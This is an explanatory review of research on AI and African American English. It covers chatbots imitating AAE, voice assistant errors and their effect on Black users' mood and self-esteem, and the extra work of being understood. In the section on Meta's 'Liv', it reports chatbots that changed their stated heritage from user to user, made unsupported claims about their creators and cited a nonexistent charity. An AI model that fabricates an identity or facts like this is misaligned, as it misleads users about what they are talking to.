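One reason Sandoval and colleagues got better ratings is that their models continued the words of a Black speaker. Readers would expect AAE there, and mainstream English might have seemed out of place. The chatbots in the other two experiments spoke to participants directly, so participants had to decide whether they wanted a machine to address them in AAE. A tool that completes a user's own text message is closer to Sandoval and colleagues' models, while one that answers a billing question is closer to those chatbots.

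Sandoval and colleagues' raters didn't know which passages came from a machine, but Finch and colleagues labeled one version "AAVE Chatbot" on their rating form and put it beside the "Original Chatbot". That label encourages people to look for mistakes and makes the mainstream version seem like the normal one.

The formality of the setting also matters. AAE is natural in an interview between acquaintances, but many speakers would themselves switch to mainstream English in quizzes, clinics and customer service. The survey participants made a similar distinction between casual and formal uses.

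The quality of the imitation depended heavily on the prompt. Sandoval and colleagues gave each model two to five examples of real AAE. When they gave only instructions, all three models refused, ignored the instructions or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. Finch and colleagues gave instructions without examples, which is closer to what an ordinary user would do. Basoah and colleagues did use examples, but still got phrases like "I'm wit it, think it's". A greeting followed by a guess leaves little room for AAE grammar, so the model has to convey the dialect through slang and spelling.

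All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may imitate AAE more accurately, which would address complaints about clumsy phrasing but not objections to a machine using AAE at all.

### Why AAE speakers preferred mainstream English

The simplest explanation for this preference is that mainstream English suited the task. In Basoah and colleagues' study, about 16 percent of participants' comments described the mainstream assistant as easy to understand and 12 percent mentioned its formality. Only 3 percent called the AAE assistant unnatural and 1 percent called it disrespectful. The researchers say people preferred mainstream English primarily because the assistant couldn't use AAE naturally or respectfully, but their counts suggest that clarity and formality mattered more. Awkward phrases may, however, have made the AAE assistant hard to follow.

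The quiz task can't fully explain why speakers of African American English preferred the mainstream English assistant. Basoah and colleagues ran the same experiment with 487 speakers of queer slang, using a mainstream assistant and one that used phrases in the style of drag performers. Participants found the slang assistant more frustrating but trusted the two about equally and had no overall preference. If the problem were that informal language is wrong for a quiz, they should have preferred the mainstream assistant too. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers produced the slang phrases by a different method, and those phrases may have been better.

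Some AAE speakers objected to who was imitating them. One disliked the thought of AI talking this way, particularly if its programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues suggest that people see AAE as belonging to those who share a Black identity, which a machine can't have. In their study of 13 Black users of writing tools, they also described a tension between tools that leave out Black language and tools that try to mimic it. However, Finch and colleagues' eight listeners liked a synthetic Black voice, which is also an imitation. People may accept a machine that sounds Black more readily than one that uses Black slang, or these listeners may have been unusually tolerant.

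Other people may prefer mainstream English because they have learned to look down on AAE. One participant, who speaks AAE, said the mainstream assistant sounded intelligent while the AAE assistant sounded "like they don't know how to speak proper English". Schools and employers have long judged AAE speakers the same way.

Expectations about AI may reinforce the stigma. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in the United States, Japan and India in which people tended to think of AI as white even when it had no face, voice or name. People who associated AI with whiteness more strongly also tended to trust its recommendations more. A participant in Basoah and colleagues' study preferred the mainstream assistant because it sounded "like an actual AI". Finch and colleagues suggest that such preferences could change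 as people get used to chatbots that speak in other ways.

Stigma and suitability are hard to separate. Someone who calls mainstream English "more professional" may simply be describing what offices expect, but offices expect it partly because of prejudice against AAE. Suitability and awkward imitation seem enough to explain the small differences in reliance and trust. The stronger overall preference probably also reflects stigma and distrust, but none of the experiments measured how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would need to test AAE written by native speakers, in casual and formal tasks, and vary whether users think it came from a machine.

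### Meta's "Liv" and digital blackface

In blackface, white performers darkened their skin and acted out caricatures of Black people. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) defines digital blackface as a non-Black person creating a Black or brown character online to gain attention or approval. Critics have also applied the term to companies that give a chatbot a Black identity.

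The best-known case is Liv, an AI character that Meta ran on Instagram and Facebook. Its profile described Liv as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller" and included a label stating that Meta managed the account. Meta launched Liv in 2023, but the character drew wide attention only after a Meta executive told the Financial Times in late 2024 that the company expected AI characters to have accounts much as people do.

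Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at The Washington Post, questioned Meta's chatbot Liv. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), she recalled that it used phrases such as "spill the tea". When she asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and its mother's collard greens and fried chicken, though it had just told her that its mother was white and its father was African American. It was also telling other users that it came from an Italian American family.

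Liv also wrote that its creators included no Black people. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reports that Liv described the team as ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. A chatbot cannot reliably report who built it and often produces the answer that a question seems to suggest, but many people repeated Liv's claim as a confession. Another Meta character, a Black retiree called "Grandpa Brian", told Morrow that its developers had interviewed pensioners through a New York charity that did not exist. Attiah doubted Liv's account, though she thought it contained some truth about the technology industry.

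Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported on January 3 that Meta had removed Liv and 27 other characters. Meta said it was fixing a bug that stopped people from blocking them, and told Morrow that the accounts were part of an early experiment. The company did not respond to NPR.

Attiah objected to the stereotypes, to an identity that changed with the audience, and to a company using a Black character to keep people on its platforms. Better grammar wouldn't have answered these objections. She also worried that someone struggling with being Black or queer might become attached to a chatbot that said it shouldn't exist. Critics have since made the same charge against a lifelike avatar with the appearance, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. Hill (2026) describes the November 2026 backlash in *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*.

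People who study these imitations disagree about whether developers should improve them. Sandoval and colleagues think better representation and service would outweigh the risks, provided users can choose and companies guard against mockery. Dunlap and McCoy leave the question open. They point to concerns that AI developers have used the work of Black artists without credit or payment, and warn that better copies of Black speech could also become appropriation. Attiah told NPR that she would rather have humans than more diverse chatbots. Letting users switch between varieties would help them avoid AAE they don't want, but it wouldn't settle who should profit from tools that produce it.

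## What repeated errors do to Black users' mood and self-esteem

Being misheard by a voice assistant can leave users angry or self-conscious, even if it wastes only a few seconds. In a 2021 diary study, 23 of 30 Black participants said that errors frustrated them, and 15 said errors made them angry. A 2023 experiment found that identical errors hurt Black users' mood and self-esteem more than white users'. The experiment was small and nobody seems to have repeated it, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

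### Two weeks of diaries

For *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African Americans to keep video diaries about voice technology for two weeks. The researchers, from Stanford, Google and the research company dScout, chose the participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey and balanced the group by age, gender, income and education. All 30 used voice technology in at least one Google product, though some of the problems they described were with Apple's Siri.

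Participants first described what usually worked and what didn't when they used voice technology. Over the next five days they logged at least three uses, recording what they had wanted and how satisfied they were. They then spent two days describing a bad experience and re-creating it on video. Finally, each did one assigned task, such as dictating an email to a colleague or getting directions to a grocery store. In a diary, people can record small annoyances that they would forget before an interview.

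Some errors had awkward consequences. Siri called the wrong person for one participant. Another person's message conveyed the opposite of what they meant and wasted a lot of someone else's time.

Twenty-eight of the 30 participants said they changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them. The table shows how many reported each emotion about the errors and about having to change their speech.

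| Emotion | About errors | About changing their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 23 | 16 |
| Bothered | 17 | 20 |
| Disappointed | 16 | 12 |
| Angry | 15 | 10 |

Ten people also felt anxious about errors, and five felt self-conscious about changing their speech. An 18-to-20-year-old from Baltimore objected that she had to change "how I speak and who I am" to talk to a machine.

Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said it wasn't designed to handle accents and slang, and six said it didn't understand their speech patterns. Three mentioned their words, phrases or names, and one of them suspected that programmers had entered only "common non-ethnic names". Five blamed themselves, for speaking too fast, for example.

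Despite these complaints, only six of the 30 participants chose race when the researchers asked which of their personal attributes came to mind during errors. Another six chose where they lived or came from. In response to a more direct question, 15 of 28 agreed that they had to change how they talked because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while eight strongly disagreed. That question named race, so it would naturally draw more answers about race.

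Mengesha and colleagues conclude that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system. Their counts don't support that contrast, since most participants blamed the system. A person can also hold both views, believing that the system fails because its makers didn't have Black speakers in mind.

Mengesha and colleagues accepted only people who already thought that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so the study can't show how common that belief is among Black users. It also had no white participants. They acknowledge that people of any race can have bad experiences with voice technology, and that a phone may dial the wrong contact just as often for everyone. White users whose phones do this are probably frustrated too. To find out whether errors affect Black users differently, researchers had to give Black and white users the same errors.

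### Why a misheard request might hurt

An experiment on how repeated errors affect Black users' mood and self-esteem drew on two ideas from psychology, microaggressions and stereotype threat. A microaggression is a brief, everyday slight that conveys, intentionally or not, something hostile or demeaning about a person's race. Repeatedly asking a Black colleague to say something again can be one. Stereotype threat is the worry that you will be judged by a negative stereotype about your group, or that you will confirm it. The psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson described it in a 1995 paper on African Americans' test performance.

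According to this argument, when a voice assistant replies that it didn't understand, it may remind a Black user of the common stereotype that Black people speak badly and are therefore less intelligent. The user would then start to monitor their speech and become self-conscious, and might think less of themselves or their group. A white American who gets the same reply has no such stereotype to worry about and would be more likely to blame something else, such as a bad connection.

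The argument also depends on people reacting to machines somewhat as they react to other people, because an assistant has no opinion of its users. Earlier research somewhat supports this. People are polite to voice assistants, for instance, and in one study they rated computer tutors with male voices as more competent than those with female voices.

### Identical errors for Black and white users

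In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel, Devireddy and colleagues (2023) tested the argument. They recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans through Craigslist pages for Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, New York and Washington, DC. The participants averaged 26 years old, and all used voice technology at least several times a week.

Each participant joined a Zoom call to help evaluate what they were told was a new voice assistant, ready for market. In fact, a researcher listened with camera and microphone off and played prepared replies in a synthetic female voice speaking white American English. Slides showed participants what to ask for, and they chose their own words.

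Wenzel and colleagues had each participant make 14 requests to an assistant, the first three as a warm-up. They randomly assigned half the participants to a high-error version, which got 5 of the 14 replies wrong (35.7 percent). It didn't understand requests for the weather, nearby restaurants and the winner of a Grammy award, played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. In the low-error version, only the restaurant request failed (7.1 percent).

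Participants then filled in a survey made up mostly of standard psychological scales. The table compares people who had the high-error version with people of the same race who had the low-error version.

| Outcome | What the survey asked | Black participants with more errors | White participants with more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | Nine statements, such as being concerned about how they present themselves | Higher | Little difference |
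| Positive mood | How strongly they felt emotions such as "cheerful" | Lower | Little difference |
| Individual self-esteem | Ten statements, such as being satisfied with themselves | Lower | Also lower, but by less |
| Group self-esteem | Sixteen statements about the social groups they belong to | Lower | Little difference |
| Rating of the assistant | Their opinion of the technology | 4.46, against 5.30 with few errors | 5.06, against 4.77 with few errors |

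White participants' slightly higher rating of the worse assistant could easily be due to chance. The drop among Black participants could not. Dividing it by the standard deviation, as in the experiments on imitation, gives

effect size = (5.30 − 4.46) / 0.87 = 0.96

This is more than twice the largest difference between the AAE and mainstream assistants in the quiz experiment. Black participants' opinions also varied much more in the high-error version (standard deviation 1.14, compared with 0.48), so some evidently minded the errors a great deal and others hardly at all.

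Part of the drop comes from a high starting point. When the assistant made few errors, Black participants liked it better than white participants did (5.30 against 4.77). They may have been pleasantly surprised that it understood them, if the assistants they used at home were worse.

The researchers had also predicted that errors would increase Black participants' negative emotions, especially anxiety, but their summary of the results mentions only a loss of positive feelings. This evidence doesn't clearly show that the errors made people more anxious, although 10 of the 30 diary keepers had reported anxiety.

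Carnegie Mellon University's account of the experiment, *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* (2024), states that white people didn't have the same reaction. That is true on most measures, but white participants' individual self-esteem also fell. About 27 white people used each version, so the experiment could also have missed modest effects on their mood or self-consciousness.

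### Race, dialect and the script

The experiment's main strength is its script, which gave everyone in the high-error version the same five errors. In ordinary life, Black users might feel worse because they get more errors, but in the experiment any difference between Black and white participants had to come from how they reacted. Both groups were also about equally absorbed in the tasks.

The experiment can't show anything about dialect because the researcher played prepared replies regardless of how participants spoke. A Black participant who used only mainstream English got the same errors as one who used habitual "be". Wenzel and colleagues also recruited people by race, not by whether they spoke AAE. Their result therefore applies to Black users whom a device mishears for any reason, including a noisy room. Frequent speakers of AAE might react more strongly because they have been misheard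 more often, or less strongly because they have come to expect it.

The survey also didn't measure whether participants thought about race when the assistant failed. The results fit the theory of microaggressions, but they also fit other explanations. Wenzel told Carnegie Mellon University that Black people may suffer more because they experience more miscommunication or more everyday racism, and "these experiences build up". An experiment could separate these two causes by including white people with accents that devices handle badly. They should react in the same way if years of being misheard are enough, but not if the stereotype about Black speech is essential.

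Some of the instructions may have made the errors more hurtful than they would be at home. The researcher told participants beforehand that "the voice agent accurately hears everything you say to it". Anyone who believed this could reasonably blame themselves when the assistant said it didn't understand. Participants were also told not to repeat a failed request, so they had no chance to correct the error. Black and white participants got the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the racial difference, but they may have widened it if Black participants were more inclined to doubt their own speech.

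The experiment's error rate is less realistic than it looks. Wenzel and colleagues based it on the 35 percent that Koenecke and colleagues had reported for Black speakers, but that was a word error rate, whereas in the experiment 35.7 percent of the assistant's replies failed. If a recognizer got each word wrong 35 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would transcribe a six-word request perfectly only about 8 percent of the time (0.65^6). In practice, errors tend to cluster, and many don't change what the assistant does. A word error rate of 35 percent could therefore produce many more failed requests than the experiment did, or fewer.

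The warm-up requests had no errors, so the high-error assistant failed on 5 of the 11 requests in the main part of the session. The low-error assistant was deliberately better than what white Americans usually get. Because the experiment compared a poor assistant with a nearly ideal one, the effects it found may be larger than those of the actual gap in service between Black and white users.

All the measurements came right after one short session, and the researchers didn't formally check whether participants believed the assistant was real. A drop in self-esteem on a survey may be gone an hour later. Many such drops could also add up, which would be more serious, but a single session can't test that. Wenzel and colleagues had begun a longer study using diaries and device logs from people's own homes, and they planned to include measures of depression and anxiety. Until such results appear,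 claims that voice assistants damage Black users' mental health go beyond the evidence.

Most diary keepers blamed the technology, but Black participants in the experiment came away with lower opinions of themselves. The same person can have both reactions. A 2026 survey, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, suggests that people may take a failure personally even when they can see that the system caused it.

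### Six kinds of harm

For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh who had had trouble with Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant or Samsung's Bixby. Participants described a frustrating experience, drew their assistant as a person, and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. From their responses, the researchers identified six harms that can follow when an assistant often misunderstands someone, some of which go beyond mood and self-esteem.

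| Harm | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Relational harm | Google Assistant entered a man's meetings wrongly, and he got the blame for missing them |
| Loss of service or benefit | The same man went back to keeping his appointments in a paper journal |
| Increased labor | A woman complained that she had to "repeatedly bend over backwards" to make Alexa understand her |
| Identity and cultural harm | Her family had to mispronounce relatives' names before the assistant would call them |
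| Physical endangerment | A woman using voice navigation couldn't make herself understood and didn't know where she was going |
| Emotional harm | A man's frustration built up when Siri got his words wrong as he dictated bad news |

Only one of the 16 interviewees identified as Black. Most were Indian or Asian American, and most were students. The researchers also chose people who had already had bad experiences. The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens to Black users.

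A Black participant who used a lot of Black slang said Google Assistant usually didn't know a word "until it becomes a mainstream word on the internet".

Several stories were about people blaming the speaker for the device's mistakes. One man's grandmother used Siri to make phone calls, and it kept calling the wrong relatives, sometimes in the middle of the night. The family assumed the technology worked and told her she was saying the commands wrong. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly. They replaced her iPhone with a flip phone. Another man couldn't get Alexa to add Indian spices to his shopping cart under either their English or their Hindi names, and wondered whether he needed "accent training".

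The grandmother's story shows that other people may trust the machine over the speaker, which neither the diaries nor the experiment could show. So someone who rightly blames the software may still have to defend their speech.

### How an assistant could recover from an error

In the last part of each session, Wenzel and Kaufman asked participants to write the messages they would like to hear after an error. When participants could write anything, they mostly wanted practical help. For example, an assistant that missed only the time of a reminder could ask for the time, or offer a choice between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., so the user wouldn't have to repeat the whole request.

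Wenzel and Kaufman then proposed four guidelines based on the sessions and on earlier research in psychology.

When an assistant mishears someone, it should take the blame. One participant suggested that it say "I might have misheard you" and then list the closest matches. Wenzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded better when an assistant admitted that it seemed to have made a mistake than when it said "Sorry, I didn't get that". That experiment didn't examine race.

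A voice assistant should sometimes affirm users by reminding them of something good about themselves. Research on stereotype threat suggests that this can protect people's self-esteem. Wenzel and Kaufman advise against praising the user's ethnicity or language, because a reminder of the identity under threat can make people feel that they fall short of it. They suggest complimenting the user's taste in music instead.

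Praise should take account of culture. A Korean American participant said that personal praise such as "you're such a loving person" would put her off, and that she would rather be praised for something she was doing. Wenzel and Kaufman also want developers to add many more names to their systems, which would prevent some errors.

It should keep these messages short and use affirmations only occasionally, because people use voice assistants to save time and may resist praise they recognize as a technique.

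Affirmation is the most doubtful of these proposals. Some participants disliked the idea even as they wrote the messages. One said that overly personal comments from a machine that didn't know her could be "very agitating", and the Black participant found it strange for a corporation to tell users "we hear you". Wenzel and Kaufman respond that affirmations may work best when people don't notice them, and that a company could use patterns in a user's everyday requests to choose the right compliment. Many people would object to a company studying their habits to comfort them without their knowledge.

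The two papers also have different implications for whether an assistant should mention race. In 2023, Wenzel and colleagues suggested that an assistant could acknowledge that it understands some groups less well, perhaps because the recordings used to train it lack racial diversity. This would rightly blame the technology for the error. But it would also bring up race just after an error, when the 2024 paper warns against complimenting the affected identity. An honest explanation may not backfire as a compliment might, but nobody can be sure without testing it with Black users.

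A repair message also depends on the assistant detecting its own mistake. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant played the wrong song and set the wrong timer without indicating an error. Better apologies wouldn't have helped with those errors, but repeating the request back before acting on it might have. One of the diary keepers asked for this after Siri called the wrong person. Wenzel and Kaufman accept that affirmations can't prevent harms such as a car crash.

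They call for an experiment comparing their messages with ordinary error messages before any company adopts them. In July 2024, Carnegie Mellon University reported that Wenzel was testing some of the affirmations. In the meantime, asking only for the missing word looks safest, because it gets the task done faster and the company doesn't have to guess who the user is.

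## The extra work of being understood, and giving up

AAE speakers repeat themselves, slow down, choose other words or change their accent when a voice assistant mishears them. Some then do the task by hand or stop using the assistant. In a survey published in 2026, 87 percent of a mostly Black group in Atlanta said they repeated themselves, and 48 percent said they just stopped. The survey included no speakers of mainstream English for comparison, and "stopping" often seems to mean stopping for a while.

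### A survey in Atlanta and three other places

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Siyu Liang and Alicia Beckford Wassink of the University of Washington questioned speakers of several American dialects between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right background and answered nearly every question. The 86 in Atlanta were mainly Black. The 61 on the Gulf Coast included Black participants and French Creole speakers, the 43 in Miami Beach were mostly Caribbean, Hispanic or Black, and the 25 in Tucson were mainly Native American. All 215 said they used voice technology regularly. A Black community advisory board in Seattle helped word the questions.

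Atlanta's figures are the best guide to Black users. The total is a poor comparison because it includes Atlanta and Black participants at two other sites.

| Answer | Atlanta | All four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 87.2% | 82.8% |
| Change the way they speak, or code-switch | 58.1% | Asked only in Atlanta |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| Get another person to control the device | 10.5% | 21.9% |
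| Just stop using it | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| Voice technology doesn't consider their cultural, ethnic or racial background | 44.2% | 53.5% |
| Assistants take their words out of context | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| Speaking clearly enough takes too much physical effort | 27.9% | 36.7% |
| Feel self-conscious about how they speak | 17.4% | 27.4% |

Respondents could tick as many answers as they liked, and Liang and Wassink didn't ask which remedy they tried first.

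Atlanta's figures are lower for all four problems at the bottom of the table, but Black users there may not have had an easier time. Participants in Atlanta answered an earlier questionnaire, which listed five more problems. One was that voice technology didn't work for the person's accent or dialect, and another was that it forced them to change how they talked. Some people may have chosen those instead of the more general complaint about their background. Liang and Wassink also recruited their Atlanta participants at community centers and at a conference of Black engineers, and engineers may cope better than most people when a device doesn't work.

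### Repeating and slowing down

Repeating a request takes the least thought, and it works well if the problem was background noise, such as a passing truck. It is less likely to work if the recognizer has trouble with the sentence itself, because someone who says "I be in my office by 7:30" a second time gives the software the same unfamiliar grammar.

People also change how they speak. Of the 129 respondents at the three sites other than Atlanta, 73 percent said they spoke louder, 71 percent said they slowed down and 67 percent said they enunciated more. The questionnaire listed these changes separately only at those three sites.

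These are people's own accounts of what they do. Cohn, Mengesha and two colleagues measured the change in recordings for *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (2024). They asked 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology to make everyday requests, such as asking for a weather forecast, to three imagined listeners: a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) gives a total of 153 recordings, which works out at 51 for each listener and only about eight from each person.

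The participants spoke more slowly and with less pitch variation to the imagined assistant than to either imagined human. In the Across Acoustics podcast interview *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, Michelle Cohn suggested that they might have been copying the monotone they associate with synthetic voices. One in six Atlanta respondents said they imitated the assistant, which would fit this explanation.

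The participants slowed down during the recordings even though nobody was listening and no software made a mistake. They had apparently learned to expect trouble and took precautions, so the extra effort isn't limited to requests that fail.

Other speakers do this too. Adults and school-age children in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* drew out their sentences when they addressed a smart speaker instead of a person, though their pitch went up. Cohn told Across Acoustics that people in general tend to speak louder and slower to Siri and Alexa, and that most earlier research was on mainstream varieties. Her experiment included no speakers of those varieties, so it can't show whether AAE speakers slow down more than others.

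The researchers found that people who reported more errors did not make bigger adjustments than the others. This is weak evidence against a link, because most of the 19 participants said that technology misunderstood them most or all of the time, which left too few people with good experiences for comparison.

The wording may also have affected the measurements. In the example Cohn gave on the podcast, the speaker says "get weather in LA on Thursday" to the assistant, but "what's the weather gonna be like in LA on Tuesday?" to a father. A short command and a conversational question differ in rhythm even when the speaker makes no special effort. Cohn also pointed out that people don't normally imagine their listeners, and said the next step was to record real conversations, including how speakers correct errors.

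An experiment without a speech recognizer can't show whether slowing down helps AAE speakers. Careful speech might restore the final "t" in "test", but it doesn't turn "she working" into "she is working".

### Changing words and accent

A man in the 2021 diary study by Mengesha and colleagues said it usually worked to speak very clearly and leave out his normal slang. An 18-to-20-year-old from Garland, Texas, noticed that she got different results when she didn't speak in her dialect. At the three later sites in Liang and Wassink's survey, between 54 and 72 percent of respondents said they changed their words or phrases.

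Speakers can't always avoid the words that voice assistants get wrong. One Gulf Coast participant said voice-to-text couldn't handle the slang word "chile", which a speaker could replace with another word. But a speaker can't replace the title of a song or the name of a cousin, and the same participant said Siri called the wrong person for most of their contacts whose names have Black cultural roots.

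Other people change their accent. Another Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it", and did so especially when they wanted a quick result. Someone else on the Gulf Coast spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward and like a compromise. An Atlanta participant who had problems whenever they used their natural dialect had learned to adjust it and wished they could "just speak normally".

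Many Black Americans code-switch at work every day, and this can win their colleagues' goodwill. Doing so for a voice assistant has no such benefit, and it often extends the effort to the kitchen or the car, where people would otherwise be free to talk as they like.

Liang and Wassink call all this "invisible labor" and divide it into three parts. The first is the practical work of repeating and over-articulating, which takes time and attention. They take this part from Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 paper on how language technologies' failures affect AAE speakers. The second is the linguistic work of holding back one's usual speech. They cite research suggesting that this may take extra mental effort for people who keep two dialects for separate settings, because they have to suppress the dialect that doesn't fit. The third is the emotional work of staying calm. A Miami Beach participant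 described telling themselves to relax because the assistant was still learning.

Developers' error rates don't measure the extra work of being understood. If a user puts on a "white voice" and the software gets every word right, the log records a success.

### An illustration of the cost

A simple calculation shows how failures add up. Both failure rates in it are assumptions made for illustration, and the results don't describe any real product or group. Suppose two people each make 20 requests a day and repeat each failed one until it works. If every attempt has the same chance p of failing, then on average

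extra attempts per request = p / (1 − p)

The table uses failure rates of 10 and 25 percent. The last column uses an assumed failure rate of 50 percent for repeats, since a recognizer that has trouble with someone's accent may well get the same sentence wrong again.

| Assumed failure rate of a first attempt | Extra attempts a day if repeats fail equally often | Extra attempts a day if half of all repeats fail |
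|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 10 |

In the middle column, the second person makes about four and a half more attempts a day than the first. At ten seconds each, the extra attempts take roughly four and a half hours a year, which is annoying but not disastrous.

People probably quit because of repeated failures in a row, which increase much faster than the failure rate. Under the same assumptions as the middle column, a request fails three times in a row about once every 50 days for the first person (0.10³ is one in 1,000) and about every three days for the second (0.25³ is one in 64). The calculation also leaves out the effort of speaking carefully on requests that succeed, and it counts a failed timer the same as a message to the wrong person.

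When Liang and Wassink asked survey respondents how often they expected voice technology to understand their dialect or accent, the most common answer, both in Atlanta and overall, was about 75 percent of the time. Liang and Wassink treat this as a high expectation, but it also means that these respondents expected the technology to fail about one time in four.

### Doing the task by hand

Correcting a voice tool's mistakes can take longer than typing. In Mengesha and colleagues' diary study, some participants said they opened the timer app themselves instead of asking Siri to set a timer. Of the 22 who explained why they were dissatisfied, seven mentioned having to do the task manually and four mentioned having to proofread or edit. A woman from the Bronx said "I might as well have typed it out myself" after having to reread and correct a dictated text.

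She had spent time dictating and then more time making corrections. A user who gives up on voice straight away at least avoids doing both.

In Liang and Wassink's survey, 69 percent of respondents at the three later sites said they completed the task manually. The Atlanta questionnaire didn't offer this as an answer, so there is no matching figure for the mainly Black group. Getting someone else to operate the device was less common, at 10.5 percent in Atlanta and 21.9 percent overall. This shifts the work to another person and reduces the user's privacy.

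Typing is no help to people who can't use their hands or are driving.

### What "just stop using it" means

Liang and Wassink describe the 49.8 percent who ticked "I just stop using it" as having completely discontinued their use of speech recognition, but the wording of the question doesn't support that. The question was what people did "to fix or deal with the challenge" when they had trouble, and stopping was listed alongside repeating and asking for help. Someone who gave up on a text message after three failed attempts and used Siri again the next morning could have ticked it.

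Many of them must have meant something like this. Every participant had reported using voice technology regularly, so half of them can't have given it up altogether. Some may have abandoned one device and kept another.

Respondents in Atlanta had no option to say they coped by doing the task manually, so someone who switched to typing might have chosen "I just stop using it" as the nearest answer. At the other three sites, which offered both options, 51 percent still said they stopped, so the missing option may not have mattered much.

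The questionnaire had a better question, which asked people whether they had stopped using any devices and why. But Liang and Wassink based their analysis of people's own accounts on three other questions, about memorable experiences, problems with dialect, and feelings.

Interviews with users in general suggest that people often stop using a voice assistant after it fails, then return to it. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), one user said that after an assistant brought up the wrong name, they placed the next few calls by hand from their contacts. They tried the assistant again one day while walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another user still thought their assistant was a very good music player but was wary of asking for certain musicians. Others stopped using an assistant completely for a particular task.

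Giving up only some uses of an assistant could still matter a good deal. Someone who uses it only for timers and the weather gets much less out of it than someone who dictates their emails, but a count of users would not show the difference.

The survey could also miss people who had given up voice technology for good, since Liang and Wassink studied regular users. The 47.7 percent in Atlanta may therefore be too high as a measure of quitting and still exclude those people.

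### What the survey can't show

No speakers of mainstream English answered the questionnaire. White Californians also repeat themselves to Alexa, and some surely give up. Without their figures, we can't tell how much of Atlanta's 87 percent is due to dialect. Tests of error rates give good reason to expect that Black users repeat themselves more often, but the survey recorded only whether people ever repeat themselves, not how often.

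The sample wasn't random either. Liang and Wassink recruited by word of mouth, advertisements and flyers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Even in a random sample of 86 people, chance could shift a figure like 47.7 percent by about ten points in either direction, so the small difference between the Atlanta and overall figures for stopping could be due to chance.

People also avoid voice assistants for reasons unrelated to how they speak. Siegert, Rech and colleagues (2024), in *User Perspective on Anonymity in Voice Assistants*, surveyed 581 people in Germany and 46 in Finland. German respondents who trusted voice assistants less, worried more about privacy or enjoyed them less were less likely to use them. Some of these links were not found in the much smaller Finnish group. A Black American who stops using Alexa could be tired of repeating herself, worried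 about privacy, or both.

### The 76 percent who "never return"

Liang and Wassink make a much stronger claim about giving up in their review of earlier research. They write that about 76 percent of people who find "the labor and concerns" excessive will never go back to voice assistants. Readers could easily take this for a finding about AAE speakers, because it comes in a passage about the burden on people whose dialects the software handles badly.

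They cite Pospisil, Sauter and colleagues' *“Totally Unnecessary” or “Simply Convenient”* (2022), a seven-page conference paper on users and non-users of voice assistants, which is a much broader subject than dialect. The word "concerns" is also broad, and for many non-users the main concern is privacy.

The 76 percent also applies only to people who already find the effort and concerns excessive. If, hypothetically, one user in five felt that way, 76 percent of them would be about 15 percent of all users. "Never" is also a prediction, and unless researchers follow people for years, they can learn only what people intend.

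So the 76 percent shouldn't serve as an abandonment rate for Black users. No such rate exists in any of these studies.

### Blaming oneself while knowing better

Some participants knew the software was at fault and blamed themselves anyway. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said that the technology wasn't made for her or people like her, but that her first thought was still to wonder what she was doing wrong "when it's really not your fault". One Atlanta participant wrote "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language", and another felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated".

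The same mixture may explain why errors lowered Black participants' self-esteem in the controlled experiment, although most diary keepers had blamed the technology. Liang and Wassink compare it to research on women of color at work, who tended to feel anger when a slight was unmistakable but shame when colleagues overlooked them, because being overlooked is ambiguous. A misheard request is usually ambiguous too, since the cause could be the dialect, the microphone or a mumble.

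Liang and Wassink don't report how many people blamed themselves in this way. They thought self-blame was strongest on the Gulf Coast, where the smallest share of people (36 percent) said they stopped. People who blame themselves for a failure may keep trying for longer, but this is only a guess because the four sites differ in many other ways.

Others on the Gulf Coast were less troubled. The participant with the "white voice" said that most things aren't inclusive and that they didn't take it "that deep".

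### Willingness to give voice samples

Despite all this, few people refused to help. Liang and Wassink asked whether people would provide voice samples or feedback to improve recognition of different dialects, and only about 7 percent said no, both in Atlanta and overall. Fewer people said yes in Atlanta (61.9 percent) than overall (75.5 percent) because more said "maybe" and wanted more information (31 percent in Atlanta, 18 percent overall).

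The question combined two different requests: to tell a company that its product misheard you, and to give it a voice sample, which could identify you. A yes could mean agreement to either one. Respondents had also already agreed to help university researchers study this problem, and they might be less willing to give a company recordings for its own use.

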